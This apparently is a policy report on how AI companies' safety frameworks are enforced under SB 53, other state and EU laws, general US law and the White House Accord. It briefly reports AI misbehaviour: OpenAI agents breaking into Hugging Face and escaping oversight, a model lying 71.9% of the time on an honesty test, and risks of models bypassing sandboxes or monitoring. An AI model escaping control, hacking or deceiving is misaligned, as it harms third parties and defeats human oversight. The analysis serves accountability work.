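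SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages that risk, and whether a large developer has complied with its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption covers only statements, so the text provides no equivalent defence for a company that breaks its framework after honestly misreading it. An honest mistake might still draw a smaller penalty, because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

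The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but the law does not explain how to count violations. If a company used a model for 60 days without a safeguard that its framework required, a court might find one violation or 60, so the maximum penalty would be $1 million or $60 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the penalty clause does not authorize anyone to order a company to stop using a model.

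The Attorney General also has to find out about the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. SB 53 does bar companies from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report violations to the Attorney General. If a company retaliates anyway, those employees can sue it themselves.

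A company may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it needs no approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. Suppose a company drops a safeguard from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without it on 2 March, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. It appears to have met the deadline, although for 30 days the public was relying on a promise the company had already withdrawn. The Attorney General could argue that the published version stayed in force until the company replaced it, because the law requires a company to publish the same framework it complies with, but the text does not clearly settle the point.

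### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over these rules began five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the preset thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests.

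OpenAI added safeguards against misuse by customers, such as automated monitors and identity checks. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework covers these safeguards in three places, all of which refer directly or indirectly to "long-range autonomy". OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

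| Place in the framework | What it provides | Does it depend on autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, description of the risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks | Yes, but this passage explains a risk and requires nothing |
| High cybersecurity, list of safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment | No condition stated, though the list refers to an appendix that discusses autonomy |
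| Long-range autonomy, potential response | If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, require a "misalignment" safeguards report | Unclear: it could cover every High model or only autonomous ones |

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, relied on the list of safeguards. It argued that the High label required misalignment safeguards, that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, and that the company had therefore broken a promise that California law now enforced (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

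OpenAI relied on the description of the risk. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring these safeguards for internal use of every High cyber model. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The spokesperson also said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

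OpenAI's reading has some support. The requirement appears beside a description of the danger it is meant to prevent, which involves an autonomous model. The entry on autonomy also makes more sense if it covers only models that have this ability. Otherwise, every model that OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025 would have needed a misalignment report too.

The wording still favours the Midas Project. The safeguards in the list carry conditions such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", so the list could have limited this requirement to autonomous models in the same way, but it does not. The appendix on misalignment also weakens OpenAI's position, because it names "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims a company could make to show that the risk is low enough, with autonomy tests as the evidence. A lack of autonomy would then be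 one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would have to demonstrate it.

OpenAI could not show convincingly that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this capability and was relying on proxies. It also conceded that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The system card also describes tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which the model was still finding new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Those results make a confident finding of no autonomy harder to defend, although they do not show that the model could carry out a long attack unaided.

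OpenAI also applied two standards of proof to the same model. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. The two abilities overlap, since a model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. If OpenAI could not rule out the cybersecurity capability, it could hardly be sure that the model lacked autonomy.

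Others found the text clear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side.

To prove a violation, the Attorney General would have to show more than that OpenAI misread the framework. The requirement concerns large-scale internal deployment, so the Attorney General would have to show how widely OpenAI's staff used the model. The Attorney General would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. People who argued about the case in public assumed that it was, but if OpenAI had designated another document, the claim that it broke its framework would fail.

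OpenAI's disclosure of the ambiguity in the system card made it harder to accuse the company of misleading anyone about its compliance. But the disclosure is also evidence that OpenAI had not put in place what the list, read by itself, requires.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Its silence therefore doesn't show that it rejected the complaint. From January 2027 the Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed from AI companies' employees, but the summary will be anonymous and may not reveal whether anyone reported OpenAI.

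The Midas Project repeated its complaint in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI's February defence would not work for a model that operated by itself for days. By July, however, OpenAI had published a new document for SB 53, and the legal position had changed.

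### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) on 28 May 2026, 16 weeks after it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In it, OpenAI states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the Californian law. The Preparedness Framework still exists alongside it.

The change matters most for the term "Critical". Tier 3, the new document's highest tier for cyberattacks, describes nearly the same capability but doesn't include a promise to halt development. OpenAI instead promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and says it may approve continued development and internal use when the risk is acceptable. If only this document binds the company, California could not have enforced the promise to halt as part of OpenAI's framework when that promise was in question in August, as Astra reached Critical.

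The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework binds OpenAI too. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description quite well. OpenAI also writes that the Preparedness Framework and the framework it named under SB 53 "together" describe its practices, and it refers readers of the SB 53 framework to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. OpenAI could reply that the law requires a framework and that it has named a different document as its framework. OpenAI's argument is probably stronger, because otherwise any safety policy a company wrote down might become enforceable, and companies would write fewer of them.

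SB 53 partly covers voluntary documents, because its ban on misleading statements applies to whatever a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk, whichever document the statement describes. If a company announced that it had met its own Critical standard while knowing that it had not, the Attorney General could act. The ban would not help much with a broken promise, since a company that sincerely planned to halt and later changed its mind may never have made a false statement.

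Anthropic had already set out its plan for complying with California's AI safety law in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the plan to 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, and describes it as the first from a major AI company. The framework sets tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control.

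In the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls the policy "our voluntary framework" and leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to separate documents. Its earlier statements might have led readers to expect the policy to become binding. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and others already followed, and gave the policy as its example. It also welcomed monetary penalties for companies that failed to keep the commitments in their frameworks.

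Gallagher criticises this arrangement as a dual track. Anthropic's detailed commitments are in a policy that does not bind it, while the binding document is vague and attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers. Anyone who judged the company's legal duties by its better-known policy would overestimate them.

Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep two documents. The law and the companies define catastrophic risk differently, and the law applies only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on its most important measures rather than expand to cover every legal obligation. OpenAI's legal document also has to satisfy the European Union, which requires companies to consider risks that the Preparedness Framework leaves out, such as harmful manipulation. If a company had to put everything into one enforceable document, it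 might drop its more ambitious plans.

SB 53 can require a company to follow a commitment in its framework, but it cannot stop the company from removing that commitment. Anthropic removed its best-known promise, a commitment to pause, on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Making the policy binding would not necessarily have prevented this. If the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it published both anyway.

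### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works much like California's law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. This office will read the frameworks as part of its regular work, whereas California mostly depends on someone bringing a problem to the Attorney General.

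Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which could supply the verification that ARI found missing in California. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have asked for the misalignment safeguards report and found out whether it existed. An audit is less useful if the framework requires little. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the company designed the document to be easy to comply with.

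The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice explains how they can show that they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Formally, a company is fined for breaching the Act, but failing to follow the Code is evidence of a breach.

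Companies also set their own thresholds under the Code. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has already reached. The company then decides what level of risk is acceptable and goes ahead only if the model stays within it. METR (2025) published a template for such a framework, based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, with headings for the acceptance decision and for estimated timelines to higher tiers. The timelines are useful because a company that has to forecast when it will reach its next threshold has less excuse for arriving without a plan.

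The EU differs from California mainly in who can challenge a company's conclusions. The European Commission's AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model itself and require changes, and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the framework itself in California, but OpenAI describes it as the "publicly available summary" of its framework for the Code, so the European regulator should be able to see a fuller version.

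Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The table compares the maximum penalties for a company with a turnover of $40 billion.

| Law | Maximum penalty | In dollars | Share of turnover | Time to take in that amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Fixed sum per violation | $1 million | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
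| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | Fixed sum per violation | $3 million | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |

California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations, and win the maximum for each, to match one maximum fine in the EU.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what compliance would cost. Suppose this company could finish a missing safeguard by delaying a model for a week, at a cost of a tenth of that week's turnover, or about $77 million. Even if the company were certain to pay one maximum penalty in California, it would lose little more than 1 percent of that amount. The maximum European fine would outweigh the cost of the delay if the company had more than about a 6 percent chance of paying it. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, and a finding that a company broke the law could damage it in ways the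 table leaves out. But the Californian penalty by itself gives a company of this size little financial reason to wait.

### Whether enforcement makes promises vaguer

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. It could use vaguer words, add conditions, or move the promise to a document that the law does not cover. If this happens often, a law meant to strengthen voluntary frameworks could weaken them.

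The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute somewhat supports this worry. OpenAI got into trouble because one line in its framework was fairly specific, and it responded by promising to make its intended meaning "more explicit" in future versions. The clearer rule would cover fewer models, only those with long-range autonomy, so more precise wording does not always make a commitment stronger.

As expected, OpenAI's legal document also commits the company to less than its Preparedness Framework does. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it "will work with" third parties to evaluate a model if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and testers are available. In the legal document, it says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. Its commitments in the legal document are most exact where the laws are exact. For example, it promises to publish the reasons for material changes within 30 days and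 to reassess the framework every 12 months. Its commitments on safeguards are mostly to do what is "appropriate".

Other evidence points to causes that have little to do with enforcement. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from a policy it regarded as voluntary, citing competition. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky on the "enormous amount of pressure" the old policy created to find models below its thresholds, which would have existed without any law. Karnofsky also said he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

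A precise commitment may also have little effect if nobody can enforce it. In August 2025, the month before SB 53 became law, xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, the company released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The rule was easy to check, and outsiders noticed the discrepancy, but no law required xAI to follow its own framework.

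Vague triggers cause trouble under SB 53 as well. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said it had also run additional ones. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but it leaves each company to explain in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

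The laws have also made companies address subjects they had left out. OpenAI's legal document, for example, covers harmful manipulation, though the company calls its approach exploratory. Even so, requiring companies to describe their approach to a risk lets outsiders criticise it.

Two companies are too few to show how much effect the law itself had. Anthropic wrote its compliance document before anyone had accused a company of breaking SB 53, and OpenAI wrote its own after such an accusation, yet both kept the law's requirements separate from their main policies. California's fine is probably too small to have motivated either company. The EU's fines are a more plausible motive for OpenAI, whose document covers both laws, but its lawyers may instead have wanted to limit what a court could examine.

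Legislators could reduce the incentive by setting some of the content themselves. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that SB 53 is better for not doing this, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical details, and points to accounting as an alternative. In the United States, a specialist nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules, rather than the companies that have to follow them, but no such body exists yet for AI.

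A smaller reform would require a company to publish a change to its framework, and the reasons for it, 30 days before the change takes effect, instead of afterward as SB 53 allows. The company could still weaken a promise, but not just before a release that the old promise would have delayed. The waiting period would also slow down improvements, so a legislature would have to exempt changes that make a framework stricter, and someone other than the company would have to judge which changes those were.

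## Enforcement under consumer, securities, contract and negligence law

Where no AI statute applies, anyone who wants to hold a company to its safety framework has to rely on general law, mainly consumer protection, securities, contract and negligence law. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim yet, so we can only estimate whether one would succeed from cases in other industries.

OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified suitable safeguards can serve as a test case for all four areas of law. The example assumes that OpenAI broke this promise with Astra, although outsiders can't tell whether it did.

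### Consumer protection

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, which courts generally follow. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers who interpreted it reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

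Vague wording protects a developer less under this test than under the frameworks. If a seller's statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. OpenAI could argue that it ended the halt by listing stricter security measures, but this would not be a complete defence if customers reasonably took "halt" to mean that work on the model stops.

Materiality is harder to prove. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but a company can rebut the presumption. Few people who pay for ChatGPT have read the framework, let alone chosen the product because of the halt promise. A case that relied on that promise alone would probably fail. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a false advertising claim, such as that outside experts test every model before release.

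The closest precedents concern privacy policies, which many American companies published before any law required them to. The FTC has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. In 2012 Facebook settled such charges and accepted an order about its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Both cases ended in settlements, so they don't show how a court would have ruled. A first case may cost a company little, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and the Supreme Court made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' money in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

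States have their own consumer laws, and *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the leading California case on what companies say about their own conduct. Marc Kasky, an activist, claimed that Nike had lied about working conditions at its suppliers' factories in press releases and in letters to universities and newspapers. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate and that the First Amendment protected its statements. The California Supreme Court ruled against Nike by four votes to three. It held that a company's factual claims about its own operations are commercial speech, which has less First Amendment protection, when the company makes them to potential customers to promote sales.

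The precedent has limits. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and then dismissed it without deciding it, and Nike settled, so no court decided whether its statements were false. In 2004 California's voters also restricted such private lawsuits to people who had lost money or property, though the state's Attorney General can still sue without such a loss. The halt promise fits *Kasky* only partly, because it concerns future conduct and OpenAI wrote it partly for regulators and researchers. A statement in a launch announcement that the safeguards are already in place fits much better.

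California is now trying this route. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "assured the public" that it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. This allegation concerns existing practice, so it avoids the main difficulty with the halt promise. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

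The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It alleges that OpenAI squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, into one week, although the framework required extensive evaluation by experts and third-party auditors for high-risk systems. Florida presents the alleged breach as evidence of unfair practices, not as a separate violation. OpenAI may answer that the requirement did not apply because it rated GPT-4o only "medium".

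The states are also asking for orders that go well beyond the frameworks. Texas wants a court-approved independent evaluator to approve every new model before OpenAI releases it to Texans, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. Eight other states want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that these models are aligned with human values, as The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports. That order would in effect be an if-then commitment enforced by a judge. But these lawsuits are mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, and a court that found OpenAI had misled parents might see little reason to restrict its research.

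### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS News and ABC News. In October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas request documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. The agency reportedly also plans to question the companies' top executives. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

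The FTC could use the documents together to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew about their safeguards. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking its framework, and a subpoena alone does not amount to an accusation.

According to *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. A complaint that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards would fit this policy, unlike a complaint that it built a dangerous model.

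Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, doubts that the inquiry will be independent. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she advises people to take reports of it with "a huge grain of salt", because the current chair has said that President Trump decides what the agency does. She doubts the FTC's willingness to act, not its legal powers. The state lawsuits are less exposed to this problem because the President does not control state attorneys general.

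### Securities law

Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement if it was material. Under the Supreme Court's test, a statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen the truth as significantly changing the total mix of available information. General statements of good intentions are usually not material.

Hewlett-Packard's shareholders lost on this point in 2017. The company's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly promoted its code of conduct, then resigned after an investigation found that he had violated it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that such a code is "inherently aspirational", so Hewlett-Packard had not claimed by publishing it that everyone at the company obeyed it.

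Investors may be able to sue over specific claims about safety. Massey Energy, a coal company, had given investors figures suggesting that its safety record was better than the industry average. Investors sued after an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, and a federal trial court allowed the case to continue. The ruling was only preliminary, and the case later settled.

The halt promise falls between these two cases. It is more specific than a code of ethics because it names a trigger and an action, but it describes what OpenAI will do, not what it has done. Investors would have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep the promise, or that it later misled them about its compliance. They might also struggle to show that the broken promise caused their loss, since a halt would also have cost the company money. They would probably lose money only if the breach led to a lawsuit, a forced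 pause or a loss of customers. A claim based on the halt promise alone is therefore unlikely to succeed.

A public share offering makes it easier to sue a company over false statements. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that OpenAI filed in June. Anthropic was preparing its own listing in November. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If that statement contains a material falsehood, buyers of those shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A law that protects many forecasts from such lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings.

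Securities damages could be far larger than California's fines. Suppose a company sold $50 billion worth of shares, and the price fell 4 percent below the offering price when the public learned that the prospectus had misdescribed its safeguards. The buyers could claim up to $2 billion, which is 2,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The company could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

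Writing "we believe" would not fully protect the company either. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if it omits important facts about its basis. If a prospectus said the company believed its safeguards were sufficient but omitted that its own safety committee had disagreed, investors would have a serious claim. Lawyers will probably respond by adding that the company may change its framework at any time, which would lower the legal risk but also discourage investors from relying on the promise.

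### Contract

A contract requires an agreed exchange in which each side gives or promises something, and a company that publishes a framework usually makes no such exchange with its readers. In 2004 a federal court in Minnesota rejected a contract claim by passengers whose data Northwest Airlines had shared with NASA despite the airline's privacy policy. The court held that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read the privacy policy. A ChatGPT subscriber who sued over the halt promise would almost certainly fail for similar reasons.

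A large customer could avoid this problem by writing the framework into its contract. The clause would have to name a version, such as the one dated 15 April 2025, or OpenAI could reduce the customer's rights by amending the framework. It should also specify who decides whether a model is Critical and what happens after a breach, for example that the customer may end the contract and recover its fees. A claim under such a clause would have a good chance of succeeding, but only the customer could bring it.

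The wording matters as much as the reference. A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment explains in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire) that the committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A government lawyer would replace "believe" and "should" with "will" or "shall", because nobody can prove that a company has breached a statement of belief.

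Government buyers can also use the False Claims Act, under which a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In *Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a supplier may be liable for hiding its breach of a requirement if that requirement was material to the government's decision to pay. If a $200 million service was worthless to an agency without the promised safeguards, the supplier could owe $600 million. An agency would have a stronger case if its contract made the safeguards a condition of payment and it refused to pay when they were missing.

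### Negligence

To win a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care and caused their harm by breaching that duty. A court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done, so breaking the promise to halt would not be negligence in itself. The court could consider industry practice and the company's own rules as evidence.

The classic case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Working radio receivers would have brought them warnings, but the tugs had none, and few tug owners provided radios at the time. The appeals court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The case was about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts cite it widely in negligence cases. An AI company therefore can't escape liability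 just by showing that its rivals took no more precautions than it did, although it would be in a weaker position if it took fewer.

A company's own policy is harder to use as evidence of ordinary care. If courts treated it as the legal standard, a company that promised to halt could lose a case that a company with no framework would win, which would give companies another reason to promise less. The Indiana Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), where a customer had slipped on a wet floor. It held that the store's safety manual could be evidence, but that the trial court should not have told the jury to treat it as Wal-Mart's admission of what ordinary care required, because a company may choose to be more careful than the law demands.

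Most American courts take a similar approach, which reduces but does not remove the worry about written policies. A jury may still be shocked that a company ignored its own rule, whatever the judge says about the legal standard. But a company without a framework would have little evidence that it had considered the danger.

Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it was expected to prevent. In the earlier example, a company could finish a missing safeguard by delaying a model for a week, at a cost of about $77 million. The delay would be worthwhile if the safeguard reduced the chance of a $5 billion accident by more than about 1.5 percentage points ($77 million ÷ $5 billion). Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, but the company's tests and its safeguards report would be the obvious place to start.

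The threshold term may help a victim more than the promise attached to it. A company that rates a model Critical has put in writing that it saw a danger, and would struggle to argue later that an attack was unforeseeable. Causation and the type of loss are greater obstacles for the victim, who would have to show that a proper halt would have prevented the attack. Many courts also do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a claim is plausible if a model injures people or damages property, but much weaker if it steals data or interrupts a business.

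The US government is still considering how far these rules extend to AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a new White House task force will consider whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, but neither his suggestion nor the task force's creation changes the law.

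### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments in full.

| Commitment | What it leaves open | A clear breach |
|---|---|---|
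| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment and ensure that models do not hack systems in unintended ways | What counts as "robust", and whether "ensure" is a guarantee | Having no such controls |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How much power the team needs | Having no such team |
| Independent assessments by an external auditor or evaluator | Who counts as independent, and how often they assess | Never using one |
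| An independent board committee that oversees the controls and receives the reports | How independent its members must be | Never designating one |

None of the commitments has a deadline, so a company without an auditor could say for some time that it was still looking for one. The Accord also carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS points out. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

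The former investment official notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four measures, and that they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly about standards. This slightly understates the text, in which the signatories also write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", words a court could reasonably read as a promise.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports the argument that the FTC could punish signatories that break these public promises. This is a prediction, though the privacy cases give it some support. The Accord also helps show that the promises are material, because its stated aim is to develop the technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.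 A company that signed the Accord to reassure its customers would struggle to argue that having an auditor was immaterial to them.

The FTC would have a reasonable case against a company that advertised its compliance but had no auditor or board committee, and a poor one if the only complaint was that the controls were not "robust". The Cato Institute asks who would decide what that word means, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. If a company keeps its audits private, the FTC would probably need a subpoena or a whistleblower to discover a breach. Enforcement also faces a political obstacle, since the agency's chair would have to act against companies that the President has said should police themselves.

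The other areas of law currently offer weaker means of enforcement. The Accord is probably not a contract, because nothing suggests that the signatories meant to create duties a court could enforce. Investors who sued over its general language would probably lose, but they would have a stronger case if a prospectus falsely said that the company already had an external auditor.

In a negligence case, a victim could cite the Accord as evidence that the leading companies consider external audits "critical" to safety. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might eventually treat the Accord as an industry custom, even for companies that never signed it. Custom depends on what companies do, so the signatories would first have to carry out the audits. Even if none of them did, a court could still find under *The T.J. Hooper* that they all should have.

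## What the thresholds have changed in company practice

A threshold has changed a company's conduct if, after a model crossed it, the company took on a burden it would otherwise have avoided, such as a delay, lost sales, or spending money and computing power on a safeguard. Nobody can observe the same company both with and without the rule, so the closest comparison is with a rival that has a similar model but no such rule. Publishing a framework does not meet this test, because it takes little effort and happens before any model crosses a threshold.

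The main studies of company promises address easier questions than whether thresholds changed company practice. These include whether a company published a framework, how firm its wording is, and whether there is public evidence that the company kept its word. The results are still useful, since a company that ignores promises that are easy to keep is unlikely to keep harder ones.

### Studies of voluntary promises

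In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, but set no capability thresholds. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

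The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. A company could score zero on an indicator because it had done nothing or because it hadn't published what it had done. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only the first fits its other figures. Three companies met two of the three indicators and the other two can have met only one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48, or about 17 percent.

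The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking and tracing AI-generated sound and images, but many companies met that commitment only because they made no models that generate either. Among the eight that made such models, the average was 84 percent, still higher than for any other commitment. Every company also reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The study cannot show that the commitments caused any of this, because it has no scores from before 2023 and none for similar companies that never signed.

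The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the promised safety frameworks were due by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 published frameworks from the 20 eventual signatories as of December 2025, so eight were ten months late. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai), publish a full framework.

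A published framework may also lack conditions for halting deployment or development. Of the 12 frameworks that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight do so for development. Only six do all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 the first four of these companies had weakened or withdrawn their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its index does not cover Microsoft or G42.

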